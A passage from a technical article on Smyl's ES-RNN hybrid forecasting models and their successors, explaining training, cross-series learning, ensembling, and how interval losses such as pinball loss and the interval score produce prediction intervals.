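Automatic differentiation calculates how each parameter affected that error. Raising the constant in the final layer by 0.01 would raise the forecast by 1%. Raising α by 0.01 would raise the level from 95 to 95.1 (if the previous level stays at 90), which by itself would raise the forecast by about 0.1%. But the higher level would also lower every value in the input window by about 0.001, which would change the network's output. If the output fell by 0.0005, the forecast would rise by only 0.05%. Increasing either parameter would reduce the error, so the program increases both, and changes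 the constant much more than α. A real update combines the errors from many window positions and from all eight quarters of the horizon.

The program then moves to the next series, keeping the adjusted network weights but switching to that series' own smoothing coefficients and seasonal factors. Redd and colleagues note that Smyl's program trained on one series at a time. If it made one update per series, a pass through 12,000 series would adjust the shared constant 12,000 times and each series' α once.

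Smyl checked the error on the held-back values after every epoch and reduced the learning rate when the error had not fallen for about two epochs. The final training run used all the data and lasted for the number of epochs that had given the lowest error, which was 15 for quarterly point forecasts. The electricity hybrids have only 35 series, so training repeats the same data far more often. To delay overfitting, Smyl and colleagues start each training sequence at a random point, so a series rarely contributes exactly the same stretch twice.

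### Shared weights and modelled dependence

ES-RNN trains a single set of weights on many series, which forecasters call "cross-series learning". They also use the term for forecasting one series from the recent values of another, which ES-RNN does not do.

Suppose a cold front raises electricity demand in Germany today and will reach Poland tomorrow. A network trained on both countries can learn from German history how demand develops after a sudden rise, and apply this once Polish demand starts to rise. It cannot use today's rise in Germany to raise the Polish forecast, because German demand is not an input when it forecasts Poland.

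The network learns patterns that recur in many series, but it doesn't estimate how two series move together. In M4 it could hardly have done so, because nobody could line up the undated series in time. Descriptions of ES-RNN often leave this distinction unclear. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), for example, states that ES-RNN's LSTM "learns the correlations and nonlinear patterns across multiple time series".

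ES-RNN produces a separate prediction interval for each series. A grid operator could use these intervals to plan for high demand in Germany or in Poland, but not to work out the chance of high demand in both at once.

### The context track

Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2022), in *Contextually Enhanced ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, added information from other series to their electricity model. The new model has two recurrent networks, which move through the data together one day at a time. The context network processes 18 countries with complete records, each with its own smoothing equations, and reduces each country's history to three numbers. The main network forecasts all 35 countries. For each one, it receives the combined list of 54 numbers along with that country's usual inputs.

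The same list goes to every country, although German demand is presumably more informative for Austria than for Portugal. Each of the 35 countries therefore has its own 54 multipliers, one for each number in the list, which start at 1 and change during training. If a number in the list is 0.5 and Austria's multiplier for it is 1.4, the main network receives 0.7 when it forecasts Austria. A multiplier of 0 would remove that number for Austria without affecting any other country.

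The context network has no target values or loss function of its own, so it learns from the main network's forecast errors. Training propagates the error in Austria's forecast back through the main network to Austria's multipliers and then to the context network's weights. The three numbers for each country come to represent whatever helps the main network forecast and have no fixed interpretation.

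Adding other series to the input would be difficult in a large collection, because someone would have to find the few useful ones among thousands, and these would differ for each forecast. A network also attaches its weights to positions in the input, so it could not use a slot that held Germany for one forecast and Spain for the next. The context list avoids this problem because each country always has the same place. Smyl and colleagues recommend multipliers for each series only if training presents every series more than about 20 times. The list also grows with the number of context series, and for very large collections they suggest choosing a representative subset.

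With ensembles of five models, the average percentage error of the point forecasts was 1.96% with the context track and 2.14% without it. Giving all countries the same unadjusted list raised the error to 2.03%. The version without context was the group's previous model, which also differed in other ways, such as using input attention only in its first layer and not feeding the original input to the upper layers. Removing the direct connections between the input and the upper layers from the new model raised the error to 1.98%, so the context track probably accounts for most of the improvement but not necessarily all of it. Training only on 2016–17, instead of 2006–17, raised the error to 2.25%, so the longer history helped even more than the context track. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka later combined a context track with outside variables in *Forecasting Cryptocurrency Prices using Contextual ES-adRNN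 with Exogenous Variables*.

### Joint input in MES-LSTM

Mathonsi and van Zyl (2021), in *A Statistics and Deep Learning Hybrid Method for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, give a single network all the variables at once. Their model, MES-LSTM, forecasts total COVID-19 cases and deaths from related variables such as tests, hospital patients and vaccinations. Smoothing equations remove the level and seasonal pattern from each variable separately. The LSTM then takes as input a table of the adjusted values, with one row for each of the k variables and one column for each of the m time steps. A further layer turns the LSTM's output into forecasts of cases and deaths, and the model restores the level and seasonality of each.

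Since the LSTM receives cases and deaths together, it can learn that deaths tend to rise some time after cases do, and then raise its forecast of deaths as soon as cases increase. Each variable added to MES-LSTM makes every training example larger, while adding a series to ES-RNN provides more examples. The joint design suits a few dozen variables recorded over the same period, but it would not suit M4's 48,000 undated monthly series.

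Mathonsi and van Zyl present MES-LSTM as a generalisation of ES-RNN, but they fit the smoothing equations first and the LSTM afterwards instead of training them jointly, so forecast errors never adjust the smoothing coefficients. They also considered smoothing equations that handle all the variables jointly, but report that these gave similar results and took more computation. The LSTM can model the dependence between variables anyway. To avoid overfitting the short COVID-19 records, they kept the LSTM small, with a size of 50 and an input window of 14 days. Their program uses additive or multiplicative seasonality, whichever fits the training data better, while ES-RNN always uses multiplicative seasonality.

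### Averaging many models

An ES-RNN forecast in M4 was the average from an ensemble of many trained models. Smyl combined forecasts at three levels. The simplest was to repeat the whole training with different random starting weights, because each run gives a slightly different forecast. Backtests showed no benefit beyond six to nine runs. Within a run, Smyl also averaged the forecasts from the last four or five epochs, such as epochs 16 to 20 of a 20-epoch run.

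The remaining level concerned which series each model learned from. In a large collection from unknown sources, a few networks that each specialise in one kind of series may do better than one network for all. Grouping the series beforehand is difficult, since series from different sources can look alike, and groups based on general statistical features may not improve the forecasts. Smyl's "ensemble of specialists" forms the groups during training:

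1. Create several models, such as seven, and give each a random half of the series.
2. Train each model once on its own series, then measure its error on all the series.
3. For each series, rank the models by their error and assign the series to the best few, such as the top two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average error on held-back data starts to rise.

The forecast for a series is the average of the forecasts from its best models. Smyl assumes that a model that fits the past of a series well will also forecast it well. This is not guaranteed, because the models are ranked on their training data.

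In Smyl's earlier work on the monthly series of M3, specialists improved accuracy by around 3%, but Smyl notes that the gain "was not stable" and depended on the data and on the quality of the models. The M4 results don't establish whether specialists help. Training them on the monthly and quarterly series, which made up 72% of the competition, would have taken too long, so Smyl split those series at random into two halves and trained a model on each. Smyl tried both methods on the yearly series, and chose specialists for the daily, weekly and hourly series without a comparison. Specialisation was also mild in most of these cases, because each series usually went to the best four of five models, so a model trained on 80% of the series on average.

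With eight runs and five epochs, the forecast for a quarterly series is the average of 40 forecasts. Smyl averaged interval bounds in the same way, so the interval's width is the average of the members' widths. Dudek and colleagues used the same three levels for monthly electricity demand. The later electricity hybrids use only repeated runs, and a few runs give most of the improvement. In the model with a context track, Smyl and colleagues reduced the average percentage error from 2.08% for a single model to 1.96% with five models and 1.93% with 100.

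ES-RNN can also be one member of a more varied ensemble. In *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, Cawood and van Zyl (2022) combined Smyl's original M4 forecasts with those of four statistical methods. The most accurate combination overall was a weighted average whose weights depended on features of each series. On daily series, where all the methods performed about equally well, only stacking, in which another model learns to combine the forecasts, helped. Like most work on ensembles with ES-RNN, the study evaluated only point forecasts.

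### Training on a graphics processor

Smyl's program ran on ordinary processors and trained on one series at a time, which was slow. Redd and colleagues rewrote it for a graphics processor, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once. Each series has its own α, but all use the same update equation, so the program can put the coefficients of up to 2,048 series in a list and update all the levels in one operation. It still has to process the time steps in order. Training for 15 epochs was 322 times faster on quarterly series and 113 times faster on monthly ones.

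Training on shorter series probably accounts for part of the speed-up. Redd and colleagues cut quarterly and monthly series to 72 training values so they could process series together, while Smyl used up to 174 values for quarterly series and 272 for monthly ones. Redd and colleagues also dropped short series, including more than 25% of the monthly ones.

The rewritten model did not reproduce the accuracy of the original. On yearly series its average percentage error was 14.4%, compared with 13.2% for Smyl's model and 14.8% for the M4 benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods. Redd and colleagues suggest that the missing attention mechanism is one reason. Their program also applied seasonal factors to yearly data, which have no seasons. On quarterly series it barely beat the benchmark's 10.2%. Only the monthly error was lower than Smyl's, and they acknowledge that leaving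 out the short series may have made the task easier. Their overall average of 11.5%, slightly better than Smyl's 11.8%, is therefore not evidence that their model is more accurate.

Some of ES-RNN's accuracy may come from details that are easy to miss. Redd and colleagues mention that Smyl's program also penalised large values in the cell state of the first layer in each stack, a penalty that the rewritten version omits. Smyl's article doesn't describe this penalty, although it refers readers to the published code as "the ultimate description of the method".

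### Smoothing the network's hidden state

Exponential smoothing can also go inside the network. Dixon (2020), in *Industrial Forecasting with Exponentially Smoothed Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposes the α-RNN, a basic recurrent network that smooths its own hidden state:

ĥₜ = g(Wxₜ + Uh̃ₜ₋₁ + b)

h̃ₜ = αĥₜ + (1 − α)h̃ₜ₋₁

Here x is the input, W, U and b are weights, and g is a function such as tanh. The network computes a new state ĥ and mixes it with the previous smoothed state h̃. If the previous smoothed state is 0.6, the new state is −0.2 and α is 0.25, the smoothed state becomes 0.4. With α = 1 there is no smoothing, and the model is a plain recurrent network.

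Smoothing gives the network a longer memory by adding one parameter, α. Dixon proves that a plain network with an input sequence of p observations has no partial autocorrelation beyond p steps. Partial autocorrelation is the correlation between two values in a series after allowing for the values in between. When α is between 0 and 1, the memory extends beyond p steps. At α = 0.1, a past state loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps. Dixon also describes a version in which α changes at every step. Based on tests on electricity, weather and share price data, Dixon argues that LSTMs are probably more complicated than such forecasting requires.

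The α-RNN and ES-RNN share little beyond the smoothing formula. ES-RNN smooths the observations before they reach the network, and the resulting level and seasonal factors have a plain meaning in the units of the data. The α-RNN smooths an internal state that has no such meaning, and it does not give each series its own coefficient. ES-RNN only multiplies the network's output by a smoothed level and seasonal factor, so Dixon's description of it as smoothing the output is inaccurate. Dixon's other criticism, that the smoothing coefficient stays fixed over time, is correct for the original ES-RNN but not for ES-dRNN and its successors, whose networks adjust the coefficients every day.

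## How the network is trained to output an interval

The network is trained to minimize a loss, a number that measures how bad each output was. For a point forecast, the loss can be the distance to the actual value. Choosing a loss for an interval is less straightforward, because we cannot tell from an actual value of 105 where the bounds should have been. Smyl used a loss whose average is smallest when the bounds are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

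### Pinball loss

Pinball loss applies to one quantile at a time. If q is a forecast of the quantile at level τ and y is the actual value, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

With τ = 0.975, the loss is 1.95 when the actual value is 2 above the forecast, but only 0.05 when it is 2 below. Minimising the loss therefore favours a high forecast, but not an extremely high one, because every value below the forecast still adds a small loss.

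Differentiation shows where the balance lies. Let F(q) be the probability that the actual value falls below q. When q rises slightly, the loss grows at the rate 1 − τ if the actual value is below q, and shrinks at the rate τ if it is above. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

As the forecast q increases, the expected loss falls while F(q) is less than τ and rises once F(q) is greater than τ. The minimum therefore lies where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the best forecast is the median.

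Smyl trained ES-RNN's point forecasts with this loss and adjusted for their upward bias by setting τ slightly below 0.5 for most series. The value was 0.45 for quarterly series, 0.47 for weekly, 0.49 for monthly, daily and hourly, and 0.5 for yearly. In slides from before the competition, Smyl (2017) suggested running a network several times with pinball loss to obtain prediction intervals. For M4, Smyl chose a loss that covers both bounds at once.

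### The interval score

The interval score of a 95% interval from L to U is

(U − L) + 40 × max(L − y, 0) + 40 × max(y − U, 0)

The first term is the width of the interval. The other two penalize an actual value below or above the interval in proportion to its distance from the nearest bound. Suppose a 95% interval runs from 90 to 110. An actual value of 105 gives a score of 20, the width alone. An actual value of 112 gives 20 + 40 × 2 = 100. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of values that a 95% interval should miss. For a 90% interval, the factor would be 20.

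The expected score changes with the two bounds at these rates:

for L: −1 + 40F(L)

for U: 1 − 40(1 − F(U))

Setting both derivatives to zero gives F(L) = 0.025 and F(U) = 0.975, so the best bounds are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Raising the upper bound by 1 always adds 1 to the loss, but subtracts up to 40 when the actual value lies above the bound. This reduces the average loss as long as more than one value in 40 lies above the bound.

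Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters can expect no better result than the one they get by stating their true beliefs. The interval score has this property. (They put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower as better, the convention here.)

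A simpler rule, the width plus a fixed penalty for each miss, is not proper. With a penalty of 100 and normally distributed errors, the best interval under that rule has zero width once the standard deviation exceeds about 40, because widening the interval adds more to the score than it removes in expected penalties. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a similar paradox, in which a rule based on width and coverage favours an estimate that shrinks to a point when uncertainty is greatest. Such a rule would also be hard to use for gradient training, since moving a bound slightly usually leaves the number of misses unchanged.

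The interval score is 40 times the sum of the pinball losses for the lower bound at τ = 0.025 and the upper bound at τ = 0.975. Smyl presents it as an alternative to separate pinball losses for the two bounds, but the two losses differ only by this constant. For the actual value of 112, the lower bound of 90 has a pinball loss of 0.025 × 22 = 0.55 and the upper bound of 110 has a pinball loss of 0.975 × 2 = 1.95, so the interval score is 40 × (0.55 + 1.95) = 100.

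### Measuring a whole set of intervals

Interval scores are in the units of the data, so an average over many series would mostly reflect those with the largest values. R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017) reported that the organisers had added a prize for prediction intervals, based on a scaled version of the score called the mean scaled interval score (MSIS). Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, define it as the average interval score over the horizon, divided by the average absolute difference between past values one seasonal cycle apart, or one year apart for yearly series.

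Suppose a quarterly series has typically changed by 8 from one quarter to the same quarter a year later. If two forecasts have interval scores of 20 and 100, their average is 60 and the MSIS is 60/8 = 7.5. If the typical change were 0.5, the same scores would give an MSIS of 120. A few series that were almost constant in the past and then moved can therefore have a large effect on the average MSIS across series.

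The absolute coverage difference (ACD) is the distance between coverage and the nominal level. For 95% intervals, coverage of 92% or 98% gives an ACD of 3 percentage points. ACD ignores the width of the intervals and the size of the misses, so bad intervals can have a low ACD. A forecaster could get an ACD of zero by issuing very wide intervals for 95% of the series and zero-width intervals for the rest.

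More realistic intervals can have the same fault. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility depends on its value, and compared three ways of constructing 95% intervals for 100,000 one-step-ahead forecasts.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
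| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three have an ACD below 0.1 points. The last method has the narrowest intervals on average, but it gets them by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value is most uncertain. The interval score correctly ranks the true quantiles first.

A worse model can even have a smaller ACD. R-bloggers' *How confident are you* describes an experiment on 1,000 simulated monthly series with a seasonal pattern. Exponential smoothing without a seasonal component had coverage of 95.8%, while the correctly specified model, with estimated parameters, had 93.8%. The model without seasonality thus had the smaller ACD, but its interval scores were about twice as high, and its intervals were 2.25 times as wide because it treated the seasonal pattern as noise.

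Coverage is also almost useless for a single short series. An M4 yearly series has six values to forecast, so its coverage can be 83% or 100%, but not 95%. According to R-bloggers, a forecaster needs at least 40 observations to assess a 97.5% quantile, so that 39 of them can fall below it.

The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, evaluates a complete forecast distribution. With the sign that makes lower values better, it is

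E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast distribution and E is the average over such draws. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 90 and 110, and the actual value is 112. The distances to the actual value are 22 and 2, which average 12. Two independent draws differ by 20 half the time, so their average difference is 10, and the CRPS is 12 − 5 = 7. A point forecast of 100 would score 12, since for a point forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error.

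In their study of electricity demand, Smyl and colleagues use an equivalent definition, twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels between 0 and 1. An M4 entry contains only a point forecast and two bounds, so it does not have enough quantiles to calculate this average.

### Smyl's interval model

Each interval model has its own network weights, as well as its own smoothing coefficients and starting seasonal factors for each series. The same series can therefore have different levels in the point-forecast and interval models, and its point forecast is not guaranteed to lie inside its interval. Smyl used separate programs for the two kinds of forecast, but later wrote that a single program could probably have produced both with a change of loss function and architecture.

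The output layer is twice the usual size, to hold both bounds. For yearly series, Smyl also added a tanh layer before the output. Smyl trained all six interval models for more epochs than their point forecast counterparts, for example 29 rather than 12 on yearly series and 14 rather than 10 on monthly ones. The monthly interval model used up to 512 months of history instead of 272. Smyl made these choices partly through backtesting and does not explain them, but extreme quantiles need more data to estimate than a median.

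A single quarterly series with 45 pairs of input and output windows supplies 45 actual values for each step of the horizon. Only about one of them would lie above the true 97.5% quantile, which is far too few to estimate it. If all 24,000 quarterly series were that long, together they would supply about 27,000 values above their 97.5% quantiles. The shared network can learn from all of these values, provided that series with similar inputs also have similar chances of extreme values.

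Smyl used the interval score as the loss, without the denominator of MSIS, and applied it to the normalised logarithms. In the earlier quarterly example, the level was 95, the seasonal factor was 0.9, and the outputs of −0.06 and 0.14 gave an interval from 80.5 to 98.3. If the actual figure is 101, its value on the network's scale is log(101/85.5) ≈ 0.1666, which is 0.0266 above the upper output. The loss is the interval's width on that scale plus 40 times this excess, or 0.20 + 40 × 0.0266 ≈ 1.26.

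When an actual value lies above the upper bound, training adjusts the parameters to raise that bound. Raising it by a small amount adds that amount to the width but removes 40 times as much from the penalty, so a value above the bound pushes it up 39 times as strongly as a value below pushes it down. These pushes balance when one value in 40 lies above the bound. The lower bound works the same way in reverse. The bounds could in principle cross, with the lower one above the upper, but the loss would then be at least 39 times the size of the overlap, whatever the actual value.

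The procedure assumes no error distribution. Smyl's network can put one bound further from the forecast than the other, and can widen the interval with the horizon at whatever rate fits the training data. The textbook formula for exponential smoothing instead puts both bounds equally far from the forecast and widens the interval by a fixed rule.

Smyl left the denominator of MSIS out of the training loss because the network's inputs and outputs were already normalised. But dividing by the level removes differences in size between series, not differences in volatility. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 on the logarithmic scale in a calm series and 0.10 in a volatile one. If both upper bounds are too low by 0.01, the share of values above the bound rises from 2.5% to 17% for the calm series, but only to 3% for the volatile one. The denominator would give errors in the calm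 series more weight. Without it, the loss gives a shift of 0.01 the same weight in both series, so training does less to correct the calm series' bounds when the network's capacity is limited.

Omitting the denominator does not change the best bounds for a single series, because dividing a loss by a constant does not change where its minimum is. It affects only how much weight each series gets when they share a network. Smyl did not report a comparison of the loss with and without the denominator.

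With the change of loss, the penalty on an uneven level probably also had much less influence on the interval models. Smyl used the same multiplier for the penalty in both kinds of model, according to the table of settings, but with normally distributed errors, the interval loss at its minimum is about 12 times the pinball loss of the median.

### From training data to new data

At the exact minimum of the loss, 2.5% of the training values at each step of the horizon lie above the upper bound and 2.5% lie below the lower one. This is because each output includes a constant that training can adjust. Changing the constant for a bound moves that bound by the same proportion in every series, and this could reduce the loss if the share of values beyond the bound were anything other than 2.5%.

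These percentages apply to all the series together, so volatile series could have far more than their share of the misses, like the first 500 products in the earlier example. The network can lower its loss by giving volatile series wider intervals, but only if the recent window, its memory of the series and the domain (such as finance) distinguish them from the others. Differences in risk that do not show up in these inputs are still averaged across all the series.

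For simpler models, the settings that give the best interval score and the right coverage can differ. Gneiting and Raftery studied about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each came from five runs of weather models, and the spread between the runs understated the uncertainty, so they multiplied it by the same factor for every forecast. The 90% intervals reached 90% coverage at a factor of 2.11, but the interval score was best at 1.72, so training the factor on that score would have made the intervals too narrow to cover 90%. The spread was occasionally tiny, and a factor large enough to make up for those cases probably made the other intervals wider than necessary.

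ES-RNN has separate constants for its bounds, so it can avoid this on average over the training set, though not necessarily within each group of series. It has no such guarantee on new data, because the network may have fitted accidental patterns in the training data, or the series may have become more volatile since. Smyl's checks on held-out values guard against overfitting, but they select for low error and do not correct the coverage.

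### Why more values fell below the intervals than above them

Smyl reports that actual values fell below the lower bound more often than they exceeded the upper one, but does not give the two frequencies. The intervals were therefore somewhat too high. The uncorrected point forecasts were also too high, and Smyl suspected that the logarithm caused their bias.

Such a bias can leave total coverage almost unchanged. If both bounds of a 95% interval are too high by a fifth of a standard deviation and the errors are normal, 1.5% of values lie above the interval and 3.9% below it. Coverage is 94.5%, close to the nominal 95%, but a company that uses the lower bound to plan for weak sales would see sales fall below it more than twice as often as they exceed the upper bound.

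The logarithm cannot cause this if the network finds the exact quantiles. A logarithm preserves order, so a value lies above the bound on the logarithmic scale exactly when it lies above the converted bound on the original scale. If 2.5% of values exceed an output of 0.14, then 2.5% also exceed 85.5 × e⁰·¹⁴ ≈ 98.3. The same holds for training, since a theorem in Gneiting and Raftery shows that a loss of the pinball type still has its minimum at the same quantile after any transformation that preserves order.

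A network that learned averages on a logarithmic scale would tend to forecast too low, not too high. If 50 and 200 are equally likely, for example, the average is 125, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100. Smyl's settings for point forecasts are another reason to doubt that the logarithm makes forecasts too high. The yearly series passed through the same logarithm, yet Smyl left their τ at 0.5, without any correction.

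Real networks find the quantiles only approximately, so the scale affects how training trades one error against another. An upper bound that is too low by half adds the same loss on a logarithmic scale whether the series is at 50 or at 200 relative to its level, while on the original scale the second error is four times as large. The logarithm may therefore have contributed, but the mathematics does not imply that it would push the bounds upward.

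Pooling the series can produce opposite biases in different groups. If the network cannot distinguish a fast-growing group from a slow-growing one, its bounds will be too low for the first and too high for the second. The constants in the output layer should balance the misses above and below the interval over the whole training set, but the intervals can still be biased overall on new data if conditions have changed. If many series grew more slowly in the forecast period than in the training period, both bounds and the point forecasts would be too high.

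Averaging the models is another possible cause, and this one does involve the logarithm. Smyl averaged forecasts after converting them back to the original scale. Suppose two models output 0.10 and 0.30 for an upper bound. These correspond to 1.105 and 1.350 times the seasonally adjusted level, which average 1.228. Averaging the outputs first would give 0.20, or 1.221 times the level. Converting before averaging therefore makes the upper bound about 0.5% higher, and it raises a lower bound in the same way.

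This matches the direction of the bias Smyl observed, but the effect is usually tiny. In a very volatile series, with an error standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, disagreement between models with a standard deviation of 0.25 would shift the misses from 2.5% on each side to about 2.2% above and 2.9% below. If both standard deviations were a tenth as large, there would be practically no shift. A change in growth therefore seems a more likely main cause than either the logarithm or the averaging. Separate counts of high and low misses for single models, on both the training data and held-back data, would help to identify the cause, but Smyl does not report them.

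### Averaging the bounds of several models

Suppose one model in an ensemble gives an interval from 90 to 110 and another gives 100 to 120. Smyl's method averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, which gives an interval from 95 to 115. This interval has a width of 20, the same as each model's own interval, so its width doesn't reflect the difference between their centres.

An alternative is to average the probabilities. If each model's forecast is a normal distribution, the combined forecast is an equal mixture of the two, and its 95% interval runs from about 91.6 to 118.4. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that the two methods give combined forecasts with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance.

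Whether the narrower interval is better depends on why the models' forecasts differ. The models might have made random errors in opposite directions, with the outcome centred on 105. Or one model might be right and the other wrong, with the outcome equally likely to be centred on 100 or 110. The table gives the coverage in both cases, assuming that the outcome varies around its centre as much as each model predicts.

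| Interval | Width | Coverage if the centre is 105 | Coverage if the centre is 100 or 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two models, chosen at random | 20 | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| Average of the bounds | 20 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Average of the probabilities | 26.8 | 99.1% | 95.0% |

Averaging the bounds improves on a single model in both cases, but in the second case the outcome still falls outside the averaged interval more than three times as often as it should. The averaged interval can also be too wide. Suppose the outcome varies with a standard deviation of 5, the centre of each model's interval has a random error with a standard deviation of 3, and each interval is widened to reach 95% coverage despite that error. Averaging many such models removes the random error but keeps the extra width, so coverage rises to about 98%.

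Averaging bounds has a stronger guarantee under the interval score. Whatever the actual value, the averaged interval never scores worse than the models do on average, because the score is a convex function of the bounds. If the actual value is 93, the interval from 90 to 110 scores 20 and the one from 100 to 120 scores 300, an average of 160, while the averaged interval, from 95 to 115, scores 100. Since the competition used a scaled interval score, Smyl had good reason to average the bounds. The M4 entry that came second for intervals also averaged them. According to Wang and colleagues, it used a simple average of the 95% bounds of three statistical methods.

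Evidence from human forecasters is less favourable to averaging quantiles. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, analysed 49 studies that collected experts' judgments. Averaged quantiles were the most informative forecasts, but a statistical test rejected their accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, compared with two for averaged probabilities. Taylor and Meng, however, say averaged quantiles may be better calibrated, because averaging probabilities tends to widen the combined forecast.

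Experts may disagree because they hold different theories, at most one of which is right. Runs of ES-RNN differ mainly in their random starting weights, so much of the difference between their bounds is probably random error, and averaging bounds works well in that case. But the runs share a design and take their training data from the same collection of series. If they all make the same error on a series, their bounds will be close together and the average will be just as wrong.

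## Other ways a hybrid can express uncertainty

Other hybrids produce point forecasts and interval bounds from a single network, estimate any chosen quantile, draw random weights, or output the parameters of a probability distribution. These designs differ in which kinds of uncertainty widen their intervals.

Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, distinguish three kinds. Noise is the variation in outcomes that would remain even with the right model. Weight uncertainty arises because a finite amount of data leaves a range of plausible values for the network's weights. Misspecification means that the new data come from a different process than the training data. Without misspecification, the variance of the outcome has two parts:

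Var(y) = Var(f) + σ²

Here f is the forecast, which varies across the plausible weights, and σ² is the noise variance. Misspecification adds to both and has no simple formula.

A network trained on pinball loss or the interval score learns the spread of its own errors on the training data. Those errors include noise and any pattern the network failed to learn. They do not fully reflect uncertainty about the weights, because training fitted the weights to the same data. Errors on new data are therefore usually larger.

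### A median and two bounds from one network

ES-dRNN, the hybrid for hourly electricity demand, uses one network to produce both the point forecast and a 90% interval. In the version with attention, Smyl and colleagues give the network the past week's 168 hourly values after scaling and seasonal adjustment, the seasonal factors for the day ahead, the logarithm of the week's average demand, and the date. The network returns 74 numbers: a median, a lower bound and an upper bound for each of 24 hours, plus the two corrections to the smoothing coefficients.

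Training minimises a combined pinball loss:

ρ(y, M; 0.5) + γ[ρ(y, L; 0.05) + ρ(y, U; 0.95)]

Here ρ(y, q; τ) is the pinball loss of a forecast q for the quantile at level τ, M is the median, and L and U are the bounds. The program divides actual values and forecasts by the average demand of the past week, so that large countries do not dominate the loss.

Suppose average demand is 1,000 megawatts, the forecast median is 1,050, the bounds are 1,000 and 1,070, and actual demand is 1,080. The median contributes 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, the lower bound 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 and the upper bound 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. With the two bounds weighted by γ = 0.3, the loss is 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.0135 ≈ 0.019.

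Smyl and colleagues typically set γ between 0.1 and 0.5. Pinball losses are smaller at extreme levels, so with normally distributed errors the bounds would contribute only about 5% to 20% of the loss at its minimum. The median therefore has priority when it competes with the bounds for the network's capacity. In M4 they did not compete because each had its own network. Sharing a network lets the median and the bounds use the same level and seasonal factors, but the loss does not force the median to lie between the bounds. ES-dRNN also calculates the loss after converting the outputs back from logarithms, while the M4 interval models calculated it on the logarithms.

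The target quantile levels are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.95, but Smyl and colleagues trained the attention version with 0.485, 0.035 and 0.96. They chose these values by experiment to reduce the bias of the median and bring the share of values outside the interval closer to 10%. An interval between the 3.5% and 96% quantiles should cover 92.5% of values. Under a normal distribution, its lower bound is 10% further from the median than the 5% quantile, and its upper bound is 6% further than the 95% quantile.

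In a simple model, uncertainty about the weights would require a correction of about this size. In a linear regression with one parameter for every ten observations, errors on new data are about 11% larger than errors on the fitted data. But hand-tuned levels widen the intervals by a similar proportion for every country and every hour, whether or not the training data include many similar cases. They also apply only to the 90% interval, so a grid operator who needs a 99% interval would have to train and tune another model.

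### Any quantile on request

Smyl and colleagues developed AQ-ESRNN, an "any-quantile" hybrid for the same electricity data that can forecast any quantile level, not just a fixed set. The network takes the level τ as an input, along with the recent history and the date. With τ = 0.95, it estimates the 95% quantile for each of the next 48 hours. A 90% interval takes two runs, with τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95. A 98% interval takes two more, with τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.99, but no further training.

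During training, the program draws a random τ for each series in a batch, feeds it to the network and uses it as the level in the pinball loss. If it draws 0.9 for Poland, the loss penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If it draws 0.1 the next time, the penalties are reversed. The network can keep the loss low both times only by adjusting its output to suit τ.

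This procedure is closely connected to CRPS. One definition of CRPS, equivalent to the one given earlier, uses F(z), the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at or above the actual value y, and 0 otherwise. To relate this to pinball loss, take a point z below y. It lies between the forecast quantile and the actual value for every level τ from 0 to F(z). At each of these levels, a short stretch dz around the point adds τ dz to the pinball loss. Integrating τ from 0 to F(z) gives F(z)²/2. A point above y lies between the actual value and the forecast quantile for every level from F(z) to 1, adds (1 − τ) dz at each, and contributes (1 − F(z))²/2 in total. Both results are half the squared difference in the definition, so

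CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ(y, q(τ); τ) dτ

where q(τ) is the forecast quantile at level τ. In the earlier example, the forecast gave equal chances to 90 and 110, and the actual value was 112. The quantile is 90 for levels up to 0.5 and 110 above that. The integral is 22 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.375 = 3.5, and twice that is 7, the CRPS found before.

If the program draws τ uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected pinball loss on a training example is half the CRPS. Each update is therefore a noisy step towards a lower average CRPS. The expected pinball loss at each level is smallest at the true quantile, so a sufficiently flexible network would minimise the average by predicting every quantile correctly. In a deep network, gradient descent may stop short of that minimum.

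In AQ-ESRNN, however, Smyl and colleagues draw τ from a Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, which favours levels near 0 and 1. About 46% of its draws fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% of uniform draws. Training therefore minimises a version of CRPS that gives extra weight to the tails. The true quantiles still minimise this version, but a network of limited capacity will fit the tails more closely at the expense of the middle.

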